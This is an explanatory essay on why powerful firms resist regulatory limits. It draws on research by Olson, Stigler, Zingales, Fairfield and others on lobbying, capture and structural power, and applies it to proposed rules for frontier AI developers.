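# Why powerful organisations resist limits on their power, and what that implies for regulating firms that control advanced AI

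## What does it mean for a firm to resist limits on its power?

Governments limit what firms may do by passing laws, writing detailed regulations under those laws, and enforcing both through inspectors and courts. Firms often resist these limits by lobbying legislators, paying for election campaigns, suing, warning that they will invest elsewhere, or proposing a milder rule instead. Economists and political scientists have studied this behaviour for more than half a century, mostly in older industries such as railways, banking, tobacco and oil. This behaviour is now relevant to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because legislators in the United States and Europe have started to write rules for them.

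"Resist" is a neutral description here. A company resists a limit whether it defeats a foolish rule or one that would have saved lives. An observer cannot tell which happened just from knowing who lobbied.

### Kinds of limit, and where a firm can fight them

Limits take away different amounts of freedom. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish information or give it to an agency, but leaves every other decision to the company. A testing rule requires it to find out certain things about a product before selling it, and an audit rule brings in an outsider to check the company's claims. Liability lets the company act as it likes but makes it pay if someone is harmed. Licensing requires the company to get permission first, which the government can refuse. Break-up goes furthest because it divides the company, which reduces its power instead of attaching conditions to how that power is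 used. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four common proposals for regulating AI: disclosure, auditing, licensing and registration, which is a duty to enter a model or its developer on an official list.

A legal limit on a firm's power has to survive several stages. Someone must first convince legislators that a problem deserves a law, which political scientists call setting the agenda. Staff then draft a text, legislators vote on it, an agency fills in the details, inspectors enforce the result, and judges hear challenges. In the United States, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before it issues the final version. A company that loses the vote on a limit can therefore oppose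 it again at the agency, and after that in court.

California's privacy law of 2018 went through several of these stages. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) recounts how a wealthy property developer paid for a ballot initiative on data privacy, and how legislators rushed out their own statute to pre-empt it. Industry groups worked on the bill's definitions and exceptions, partly by supplying language for it, rather than trying to defeat it. When a new state agency took over enforcement, the large technology firms commented on its proposed rules, funded white papers and hired former officials to run their compliance departments. Dickinson is a law professor who opposes most technology-specific legislation, so the story suits his thesis. But he also concedes, against that thesis, that the law expanded users' rights and that everyone involved may have acted in good faith.

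### Five ways to respond to a rule

A hypothetical rule makes the possible responses easier to compare. Suppose a legislature proposes a rule for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. An independent laboratory would have to test each model for dangerous abilities, and the company would have to send the results to a safety agency sixty days before releasing it.

Blocking a rule means preventing it from ever binding anyone. The developers might persuade a committee chair not to schedule a vote, or a court to strike the law down before it takes effect. They might also get a higher level of government to override it. In the United States, a national law can displace state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption.

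A weakened rule stays in force but requires less. For example, the company's own staff might run the tests instead of an independent laboratory, or the computation threshold might rise until the rule covers only models that nobody has built yet. A low enough cap on fines can have the same effect.

Delaying a limit changes only when it takes effect. The sixty-day duty stays as drafted but starts in three years, or a lawsuit suspends it while the judges deliberate. This might be a modest concession in a slow-moving industry, but several generations of AI models could come out in the meantime. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of a proposal to override state AI laws for that long, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

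A firm evades a rule when it avoids the rule's effects after it is in force, without changing its wording. For example, a developer might train its next model just under the rule's threshold, describe a release to a million customers as a limited preview, or release the model from a country that has no such rule. Some evasion breaks the law, but much of it is legal.

Reshaping is the hardest of the five to recognise, because the final rule may be as strict as the one first proposed, or stricter. The developer persuades the agency to adopt the developer's in-house tests as the official ones, so that it passes on the first day while its competitors have to rebuild their procedures. Alternatively, the developer gets the duty moved from the companies that build models to the companies that use them. Dickinson describes dominant technology firms promoting standards that mirror their internal practices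 and presenting them as "best practices", knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to comply.

In practice the categories overlap. A higher threshold weakens the testing rule, and it also reshapes the rule if it exempts one particular company. The distinctions still matter for measuring corporate success. Someone counting blocked bills would record the California privacy law as a defeat for the technology industry, but according to Dickinson, the largest firms ended up with a framework that reinforced their advantages.

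### Influence through action and through position

A firm can influence rules through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donating to campaigns, hiring former officials or funding research. This is called instrumental influence. A firm can also have influence because a government depends on its investment, services or knowledge. This is called structural power, and it can operate even if the firm never lobbies.

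In *Structural Power in Latin America*, the political scientist Tasha Fairfield (2016) shows both in a tax dispute in Chile. She reports that Chilean business owners in the richest 1 per cent received more than 22 per cent of national income and paid average effective tax rates of roughly 15 per cent. In 2014 President Michelle Bachelet proposed to raise more tax from the wealthiest and spend it on education. Entrepreneurs said that investment would stop and unemployment would rise, and the government gave way on core parts of the bill. A leader of the student movement complained that the people issuing this warning would also decide whether it came true.

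Fairfield adds that the threat of lost investment works only if policymakers believe it, a condition that older theories of structural power tended to neglect. Even expert economists may disagree about how a given reform would affect investment. By lobbying, a business group with good access to newspapers and ministers can make officials worry about an economic loss they had not expected, so its instrumental influence adds to its structural power. Fairfield's related article, *Structural power in comparative political economy*, argues that business shapes policy when either kind of power is strong, and does so more consistently when both are. Both kinds can be overcome, as when mass student protests in 2011 and 2012 broke what she calls business's implicit veto over tax policy. But no comparable movement campaigned for the reform while the bill was under negotiation, and business used the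 opening to win its concessions.

Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, treats structural power as a set of mutual dependencies between states and large firms, in which neither side is guaranteed to win. After the 2008 financial crisis, observers often described the American government as hostage to banks too big to fail. Culpepper points out that the biggest banks in the American market also make most of their money there, so they need the goodwill of American authorities. An AI developer that wants to sell in a large market depends on that market's authorities in a similar way.

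Structural power is much harder to observe than lobbying. Suppose legislators drop a proposed testing rule because they fear losing a company's planned data centre, though the company never contacted them. A lobbying register would contain no record of the company's influence. Studies that rely on lobbying records will therefore tend to understate the influence of firms on which a government depends.

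### Influence is not yet capture

Regulatory capture is narrower than corporate influence, though people who object to such influence often call it capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. The outcome may be the content of a rule, how officials enforce it, or how the institutions that regulate are designed.

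Regulatory capture requires both that companies influence a policy and that the policy is bad for the public. If developers lobby for independent testing, get it, and the tests prevent accidents, they have influenced policy without capturing it. If they lobby against a good testing rule and lose, there is no capture either. And if legislators write a useless rule through carelessness, the policy has failed, but no company is to blame.

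Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss of Harvard Business School use a stricter test for regulatory capture. Regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" by the industry's intent and action, as quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, so a single bad clause would not qualify. The difference matters for AI because most of the rules are too new to have shown a repeated pattern. Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that AI policy has already been captured while the debates over it continue.

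A rule that matches what an industry wanted is not enough to show that the industry influenced it, since officials may have reached the same view for their own reasons. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter on this point and try to study the mechanism more directly by examining what firms send to regulators. They collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and extracted the evidence that each comment cited. The comments gave little support to the theory of information capture, which holds that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material. For a comment of a given length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did. This result does not cover private meetings, and the researchers left out reports attached as appendices, where a company might well put its own data.

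Capture can produce too much regulation as well as too little. In the classic theory, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms obtain regulation that keeps competitors out. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI still use "capture" in this sense. Suppose the largest developers support a version of the testing rule that makes every developer pay for a six-month evaluation, however small the developer or harmless its model. Large companies could afford the evaluation, but a university laboratory could not. The public would lose competition and research, and testing harmless models would not make anyone safer. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could consolidate market power among a few well-resourced companies in this way. It extends many of the same concerns to registration, disclosure and auditing.

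Industry influence probably leads to under-regulation more often than over-regulation, at least outside AI. Moss and Carpenter, writing about regulation in general, judge that industry pressure to reduce its scope, which they call corrosive capture, is now considerably more common than pressure to expand it. Most of the policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 also worried about AI rules being too weak or absent. A single rule can also regulate both too much and too little, if it requires paperwork that small firms cannot manage but does little about the dangers it was supposed to address.

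Companies also use accusations of regulatory capture as a lobbying tool. A company that dislikes a safety rule can say that its larger rivals wrote the rule to protect themselves, which may be true but is also convenient for the company. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these complaints are sincere.

### Why firms have a legitimate part in the process

Hardly anyone in this literature recommends shutting companies out of the discussion altogether, even though that could avoid capture. Officials who write a testing rule need to know how long an evaluation takes, which tests give repeatable results and what happens to a model between training and release, and companies hold much of that knowledge. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable for this reason. Regulators seem to agree. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former officials of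 the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

Companies do not share knowledge neutrally. Dickinson argues that officials who lack expertise turn to the dominant firms for it, and that those firms have strong reasons to frame problems in ways that favour the rules they can most easily satisfy. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technologies to general law on fraud, negligence and contract. This conclusion goes further than his evidence, since the same facts would also support hiring more experts into government to check what the companies tell officials.

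He is more convincing when he says that some proposed rules are bad. For example, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at the panel Keith covered that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. Schruers speaks for an interested party, but such a contradiction is a real defect no matter who points it out, and legislators would want to hear about it before the vote.

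A harder problem is that the definition of capture depends on "the public interest", and people disagree about what that is. The sixty-day wait in the invented rule might stop a dangerous model, but it might equally delay one that helps doctors. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much weight one gives to safety against innovation, and the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation between them. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and defining capture as a departure from a statute's purpose. This works reasonably well for an agency with a settled mandate. It helps much less with AI, where people often disagree about whether there should be a statute and what it should contain, and where industry may have helped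 to write the statute used to judge capture.

Opposition to the AI companies is not a reliable guide to the public interest either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists other groups whose livelihoods AI may threaten, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. These groups can also press regulators for rules that protect them. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say which public goal the rule has failed and give some evidence that the industry caused the failure.

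### The companies and the rules now in question

The main frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. A House draft of June 2026 would have subjected these four companies to audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Meta, the French company Mistral and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also build large general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act already places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and California enacted a transparency statute for frontier developers in 2025. A Utah bill that died in the state senate in 2026 applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days, and would have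 given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same threshold and covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its original text would have barred states from adding their own obligations in those areas, but in November 2026 one of its two sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group called for AI liability rules and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That authority would come close to licensing, while most of the other American proposals would require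 disclosure, reporting and audits.

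## Why do large organisations resist limits?

Companies dislike limits because limits usually cost them money. It is less obvious why companies do more to oppose limits than the public does to support them, even when the public has more at stake. Economists have proposed several explanations based on profit, and sociologists have added others based on the people who run organisations. These explanations lead to different predictions about which limits a company will fight and which it might welcome.

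### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

A rule might cost five firms $1 billion each a year and be worth $80 a year to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $8 billion a year and the firms would lose $5 billion, so the country would be $3 billion a year better off.

Now suppose that a $50 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points. That is worth $100 million to each firm in the first year alone, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four gave nothing. The public could fund an equally large campaign for the rule at 50 cents each. If it were equally effective, each person would get an expected benefit of $8. But a person who keeps the 50 cents still gets the $8 if everyone else pays, and 50 cents achieves nothing if nobody else does, so hardly anyone has a reason to contribute, or even to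 find out that the rule exists.

This is a collective action problem, in which each member of a group gains by leaving the effort to others. The economist Mancur Olson made it central to the study of politics. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that self-interested people in a large group will not organise to pursue a common interest unless someone forces them or rewards them separately for taking part. Many social scientists had previously assumed that a common interest was enough to make people organise.

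Small groups can act together more easily. If the campaign cost more than it was worth to any single firm, the five could still split the bill, and each could see whether the others had paid. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson says such firms have a reason to bargain with one another, while two members of a group of a million do not. He also expects the biggest members of a small group to pay more than their share. If one of the five firms stood to lose $3 billion, it might fund the campaign alone while the other four benefited for free.

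Large groups sometimes organise, usually by offering something that only members can have. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer insurance, referrals and journals. Consumers have no equivalent, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation that worked mainly in their interest.

The theory is better at explaining who organises than who wins. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, the economist Sam Peltzman points out that American industries opposed the consumer reforms of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s, all of which became law anyway. Some people also join campaigns out of conviction, a possibility that Olson acknowledged but thought was usually unimportant in practice.

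### Rules that companies want

Olson argues that an industry can organise more easily than the public, but he doesn't say what the industry will ask for. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed for its own benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from government: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and help fixing prices.

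Established firms often prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although Stigler estimated that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. He argued that the industry still favoured quotas because existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted.

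Stigler found a similar pattern in American truck weight limits in the 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. States set looser limits where trucks threatened the railways less, where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. Stigler's second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results, as he acknowledged.

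If Stigler is right, a company will resist a rule that lets competitors in and support one that keeps them out. A costly safety rule may keep competitors out even if nobody intended it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives drug approval in the United States as an example. Lancieri and Zingales mention that Hewlett Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs.

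Stigler treated regulation that really hurts an industry as exceptional, and an assessment in ProMarket lists this overclaiming first among his article's main weaknesses. Peltzman thinks that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation and then shape it once it exists. One reason they resist is that companies and their lobbyists spend years learning how to deal with particular institutions, and a major change makes that knowledge useless.

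Companies can have a reason to defend even a bad arrangement, as Peltzman saw when he worked on transport reform for the Nixon administration in 1970 and 1971. Federal regulation kept freight prices high, and trucking companies and their unionised workers lobbied hard to preserve it. Stigler's theory explains their lobbying well enough, but not why the railways and the businesses that shipped goods, which stood to gain from more competition, did not actively lobby for change. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, warned the White House that the truckers had frightened many of his members, and the administration dropped the plan. Ford revived it as president in 1975, when inflation and the losses of a nationalised railway had made the old system expensive to keep. Within five years, every item on the 1971 agenda had become law.

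### How market power becomes political power

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) argues that market power increases both a firm's ability to gain political power and its need to do so. A company with many close competitors, by contrast, has little to offer an official and few excess profits for a government to take.

A large company's ability to influence officials grows partly because they expect the company to survive. Open bribery is rare in rich democracies, so a company may instead promise an official a well-paid job after leaving government. Zingales observes that such a promise from Citigroup meant little at the height of the 2008 financial crisis, because people doubted that the bank would last, while one from JPMorgan Chase was more credible.

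Large firms resist limits to protect their rents, meaning profits above what they would earn under full competition. A government can take these rents through taxes or price controls, or hand the market to someone else. Zingales thinks the danger is greatest for a company that got its position by arriving first rather than by having better technology or skills, because little is lost when someone else takes over.

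If the company then uses its political power to block competitors, its market power grows further. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. He argues that how far it can go depends on conditions outside the market:

- the main source of political power, which may be control of the army and police or the consent of voters;
- the media market, because owners and advertisers can suppress news just as government censors can;
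- the independence of prosecutors and courts;
- the laws on campaign finance;
- the dominant ideology, including how people view the influence of business.

Zingales counts six conditions, perhaps because he treats prosecutors and courts separately. He adds four characteristics that make an individual company more influential: it can make credible long-term promises, it employs many of the people with a particular skill, it can present its interests as part of a noble cause, and it has ways to control its public image, such as advertising, media ownership or research funding.

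Zingales's evidence is mostly historical. The East India Company received a 15-year monopoly from the English Crown in 1600 and kept at least part of it for 233 years, helped by lobbying, bribes and a large loan to the Treasury. He also describes the video rental chain Blockbuster, whose network of shops was a huge barrier to competitors until people could rent films over the internet. Market power can therefore disappear before a company turns it into anything more lasting.

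More systematic research supports the link from political influence back to market power. *Political Activism and Market Power* (Ferracuti, Michaely and Wellman, 2025) found that politically active firms gained market power when government policy was unusually uncertain.

A company might also escape regulation without lobbying. *Market Power Is Power* (Gratton and Lee, 2026) models a company that makes an irreversible investment in technology before voters decide how to regulate it. The investment changes what voters later want; for example, they may hesitate to ban a product that has already replaced the alternatives. In the model, reforms aimed at political influence do little to reduce the company's power to avoid regulation, which matches standard measures of its market power.

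### Why a merger might increase lobbying

Companies that win a favour from the government may lose much of the benefit by competing with one another. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) uses this idea to explain why firms might lobby more after they merge.

The model begins with two companies that sell the same product at a price of A + R − Q. A is the size of the market, Q is the companies' total output, and R is how far government policy favours them, for instance through a tariff on foreign rivals. Each unit costs 1 to make. The official who chooses the policy would prefer R to be zero and suffers a loss of wR²/2 from any other choice, where w measures how much the official minds. The companies lobby first and then decide how much to produce. In equilibrium, the official chooses the R that maximises the industry's profits minus this loss, and the companies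 spend just enough on lobbying to compensate the official for it.

If the two companies compete, their combined profits are 2(A + R − 1)²/9. If they merge, profits are (A + R − 1)²/4, which rise faster as R increases. Suppose A = 11 and w = 1. The competing companies obtain a policy of R = 8 and spend 32 on lobbying, while the merged company obtains R = 10 and spends 50. The market and the official are the same in both cases, but competing companies respond to a favourable policy by producing more, which lowers the price and gives part of the benefit to customers. A merged company keeps more of the benefit, so it has more reason to spend money on lobbying.

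With a very large number of companies, competition would remove the whole benefit and none would lobby. The model also includes the cost of setting up a lobbying operation. A merged company can justify a higher set-up cost, so some mergers should lead companies to lobby for the first time.

The model deals with policies that favour established firms. The same reasoning should apply when those firms resist a limit that burdens all of them, since competing firms would pass on to customers part of what they saved by defeating it. The reasoning applies less well to a rule that helps one established firm and hurts another. Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge that a merger between two such firms could reduce lobbying, because they would no longer be fighting each other.

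The study tested the theory with data on American companies, mostly publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. It treated firms that eventually merged as a single unit throughout, adding together their lobbying even in the years before the merger. Otherwise, combining two firms' lobbying budgets would have looked like an increase in lobbying.

Their first design compares lobbying before and after each merger, allowing for revenue, industry trends and the election cycle. Mergers come in waves, so the second design uses the waves in the industries where a company earned its revenue to predict how many mergers it would make. It then tests whether those predicted mergers led to more lobbying.

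Both designs show that mergers increased lobbying, on average by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or roughly 15 to 35 per cent of what merging firms usually spent. The first design implies an increase of about $140,000 a year and the second about $300,000. Cowgill and colleagues' summary for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum describes the $70,000 to $180,000 as annual, but the paper's tables use half-years. The increases were larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry, as the model predicts. Trade associations also spent more. Donations by companies' political action committees rose by only about $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and in some versions of the analysis this rise was not distinguishable from chance.

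Neither design can prove that the mergers caused the lobbying. A new chief executive who liked both acquisitions and political campaigns would produce the same pattern in the first design. The second is less exposed to this problem, but a change in technology or regulation might both set off a wave of mergers and give companies more to lobby about. The researchers found evidence against two other explanations. Lobbying barely rose in the six months before a merger, so companies were probably not just seeking approval for the deal. Executives also did not talk more about political risk on calls with investors after a merger, as they might have if it had attracted hostile attention.

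More importantly for understanding resistance, the study does not show what the companies lobbied for. They may have been fighting limits, seeking protection from competitors, or both. Cowgill and colleagues call their results "far from conclusive" and cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

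### Leaders, dependence and mission

The people who run a company have interests of their own, although the economic theories treat it as if it had a single interest. The sociologist Robert Michels studied European socialist parties and trade unions, above all in Germany, for his book *Political Parties* (1911). These organisations were committed to democracy, yet a small group of officials came to control each of them. The officials had the expertise, ran the party newspapers and depended on the organisation for their income and status. Michels argued that they became cautious and came to treat the organisation's survival and their own place in it as goals in themselves. He called the tendency towards rule by a few the iron law of oligarchy.

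Michels's argument, though not about companies, suggests that executives will resist a limit on their own authority even if it would benefit shareholders. Zingales gives an example from after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress told the financial regulator to make it easier for large investors to nominate their own candidates to company boards. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued over the resulting rule and won, and the regulator abandoned it. The rule would have shifted power from managers to owners, so the lawsuit is hard to explain by company profits alone. The executives might reply that investors with short-term aims would have damaged their companies. Leaders can also favour their own interests only up to a point, because, as Olson noted, organisations that do nothing for their members often perish.

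Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organisation depends on others for things such as money, materials, staff and legal permission, and whoever controls something essential can make demands. Managers therefore try to find alternatives, merge with suppliers or gain influence over the people they depend on. This suggests that companies will care about who controls a limit as well as what it costs. A company might accept a $1 billion tax but fight a licence that costs half as much if an agency could refuse to renew it. The five firms in the earlier example would care only about the cost.

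Leaders may also resist limits because they believe their organisation does good and limits would hinder it. Collis Huntington, who built railways in nineteenth-century California, wrote that if a politician would not do right without a bribe, it was "a man's duty to go up and bribe". He may have believed this, but he also grew rich from what he considered right. Zingales gives the example of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, which could present its interests as part of the goal that every American should be able to borrow to buy a house. Outsiders can rarely tell whether leaders believe such arguments, because sincere and insincere leaders say the same things in public. A company giving up a large profit for its mission, when it had nothing else to gain, would be better evidence of sincerity.

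### A rule for everyone or for one company

A company can resist a limit on itself and sincerely want the same limit for the whole industry. Suppose that two companies sell similar AI models, and that an accident at either would frighten customers away from both. Testing a model properly costs $1 billion a year, and each company that tests its models saves both companies $1 billion a year in expected losses.

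Each company's testing costs it $1 billion and saves both companies $1 billion each. If a law makes both companies test, each pays $1 billion and saves $2 billion, so each is $1 billion better off. If the law binds only one of them, that company pays $1 billion and saves $1 billion. If it also loses $2 billion of business to its rival, which can release models sooner, it ends up $2 billion worse off and the rival ends up $3 billion better off. Neither company would test voluntarily, because a company that tested alone would also end up $2 billion worse off.

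The two companies face the kind of problem that Olson described for the public, and the law solves it by forcing both to contribute. A company in this position should support a rule that covers all its competitors and oppose one that covers only companies in its own country. But it risks little by voicing that support when no such rule is likely to pass. Its support is more credible when it backs a specific bill that has a real chance of passing and whose penalties would apply to the company itself.

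### Firms that accept limits

Some companies accept limits that give them no obvious advantage over their competitors. One reason is that they need customers' trust. Customers who cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one may avoid both. A careful company cannot easily prove that it is careful, so an outside inspection can help it sell its product.

Legal certainty can also be worth paying for. Suppose a company is about to build something that will last twenty years. It can accept a rule that costs $1 billion, or fight it and face an even chance of no rule or a later one that costs $3 billion. Fighting has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, so the company does better to accept. Its choice depends on how the rule compares with what would probably happen otherwise, whereas the example of the five firms assumed that the alternative was no rule at all. So a company's support for a rule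 is weak evidence of how strict the rule is, because the company may expect something stricter if that rule fails. This may be one reason some AI developers ask for regulation.

Companies may accept a limit and still fight over its terms. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the largest American meatpackers wanted federal inspection, partly because European governments had restricted imports of American meat. When Congress debated a stricter inspection law in 1906, the packers opposed a proposal to make them pay for the inspectors, and the final law left the cost to taxpayers.

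## By what means do firms influence the rules that bind them?

To change a law, a company needs a legislator, an official, a judge or a large number of voters to act, and it can usually offer them something they want. Campaign money is the most familiar offer, though researchers disagree about how much difference it makes. Officials often have more use for information, which companies can supply far more easily than the public can.

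### Facts, figures and draft clauses

Agencies rely on companies for much of the technical knowledge that goes into a rule. Companies send engineers and lawyers to explain what each version would cost, and the agency's staff put some of what they hear into the draft. Everyone who comments later has to start from that draft.

In the United States, firms exert much of their influence on a rule before the public sees a proposal. Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, reports that agencies spend about twice as long preparing a proposed rule as turning it into a final one. Officials held 450 meetings with interested parties before they proposed the Volcker rule, which restricts speculative trading by banks. Financial institutions and their representatives accounted for 93.1 per cent of those meetings.

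Wagner, Barnes and colleagues (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, found a larger imbalance in 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. According to Pierce's account of their figures, regulated firms met officials about 170 times as often as groups that stood to benefit from the rules did, and in more than half of the cases officials met only the firms. Firms also supplied 81 per cent of the detailed comments. Of the changes the agency made in response to comments, 83 per cent weakened the rule.

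These figures do not prove that the meetings weakened the rules. An agency has to ask manufacturers what their equipment can do, and it may propose a strict rule at first because it expects to relax it later. But groups that favour strict rules have little chance of correcting a company's claims in meetings they do not attend. American courts add to the problem by striking down final rules that differ too much from the proposed version. Officials therefore try to settle the main questions before they propose a rule, which leaves less to influence during the public comment period.

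Comments can still change a rule, at least when businesses write them. Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Business comments influenced the final rules, but other comments did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. The average rule drew fewer than 60 comments, so these were mostly not famous disputes. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006), a separate study of 40 rules, found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention.

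Later research found similar patterns elsewhere in the process. The White House budget office reviews many rules before they become final. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 of these rules. A rule was more likely to change during the review if only business groups had lobbied the office, but lobbying by public interest groups alone had no such effect. *Comments That Count* (2026) examines letters to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, about how companies should govern themselves. Letters from public companies were more likely than others to lead to changes their writers wanted, particularly changes that favoured managers. Many of the companies that wrote had weak governance, which fits the idea that executives also fight limits on their own authority.

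A comment that an agency has to take seriously is expensive to write. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* describes a study by Carpenter and co-authors (2022), who compared more than 260,000 comments on the rules implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, with data on the commenters' wealth, political spending and lobbying. Wealthier organisations commented more often and had more success in changing the agencies' text. The legal and technical quality of their comments explained much of this success, while their campaign donations and lobbying budgets explained little. However, one of the co-authors, Steven Rashin, had earlier studied thousands of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and found no link between an organisation's resources and its success. Tran and colleagues also found, in comments on AI, that companies do not always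 send better evidence than other commenters.

Companies sometimes draft the legal text themselves. In 2013 the *New York Times* reporters Eric Lipton and Ben Protess compared a House bill on banks' derivatives trading with a draft from Citigroup, and found the bank's recommendations in more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines. Citigroup may not have changed anyone's mind. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying is mostly a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. If a legislator wants to loosen a banking rule but has no staff who can draft the clause, a lobbyist can do it for free.

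### Hiring people who know the officials

Companies also hire former government staff, either directly or through lobbying firms. These people know how a committee or agency makes decisions, and they can call old colleagues and expect an answer. Lobbyists often say that clients pay for this knowledge, though critics suspect they are paying for the contacts.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the value of lobbyists' connections from the value of their expertise. They used the half-yearly reports that American lobbying firms must file to follow lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress. When a senator leaves office, a former aide still knows as much about law and procedure but loses a contact in the Senate. The researchers compared lobbyists in this position with others whose former employers, from the same party and chamber, were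 still in office.

When a US senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator brought in 24 per cent less revenue. The fall was immediate and lasting, with no sign of decline beforehand. In the 2011 version of their paper, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated the loss at about $182,000 a year for a lobbyist with median revenue. That overstates the individual's loss, because the calculation counts the full value of a contract for every lobbyist named on it. Lobbyists lost most when the departing politician had served on one of the powerful committees that handle taxes and spending. The researchers detected no loss when the politician had sat on none of these committees.

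So clients pay for access to particular people. But about three quarters of the revenue remained, and skill and other contacts could explain much of that. The study also measures what clients were willing to pay, and they may have overestimated what access could achieve.

Less is known about former insiders who lobby agencies, where officials make most policy decisions (Dwidar and Thomas, 2024). Many people who do this work do not appear in the lobbying records. In *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, Libgober and Carpenter (2024) explain that exceptions in the American disclosure law let powerful advocates describe their work as legal work.

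### Paying for research and for allies

Officials are more likely to believe a professor, a think tank or a patients' charity than a company talking about its own product, so companies have a reason to fund people who will make their case. A company can fund organisations that already agree with it so that they speak more often, or fund others in the hope that gratitude will change their minds.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs that companies influence American federal rules through the non-profits they fund. It matched comments on rules proposed from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of foundations linked to large companies. If a company's foundation had given a non-profit money in the previous year, the non-profit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. The study compared the same pairs with and without a recent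 grant, which accounts for interests that a company and a non-profit always share.

The recipients' comments also resembled the company's more closely than other groups' comments did. The resemblance was greatest in the year after a grant, and the researchers checked that it did not come from groups using the same words to argue the opposite. When a recent recipient had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written, and the agency was more likely to cite the company by name.

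Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Charities may have sold their opinions, or companies may have given money to charities that had just come to share their view on a particular rule. The second explanation would require companies to time their grants very precisely. Even then, officials who did not know about the money would mistake the charity's comment for independent support and overestimate how widely people shared the company's view, although nobody had said anything insincere.

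One of the study's examples looks more like a change of mind. An American association of children's dentists had called soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay, but it began to describe the evidence as unclear around the time the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million.

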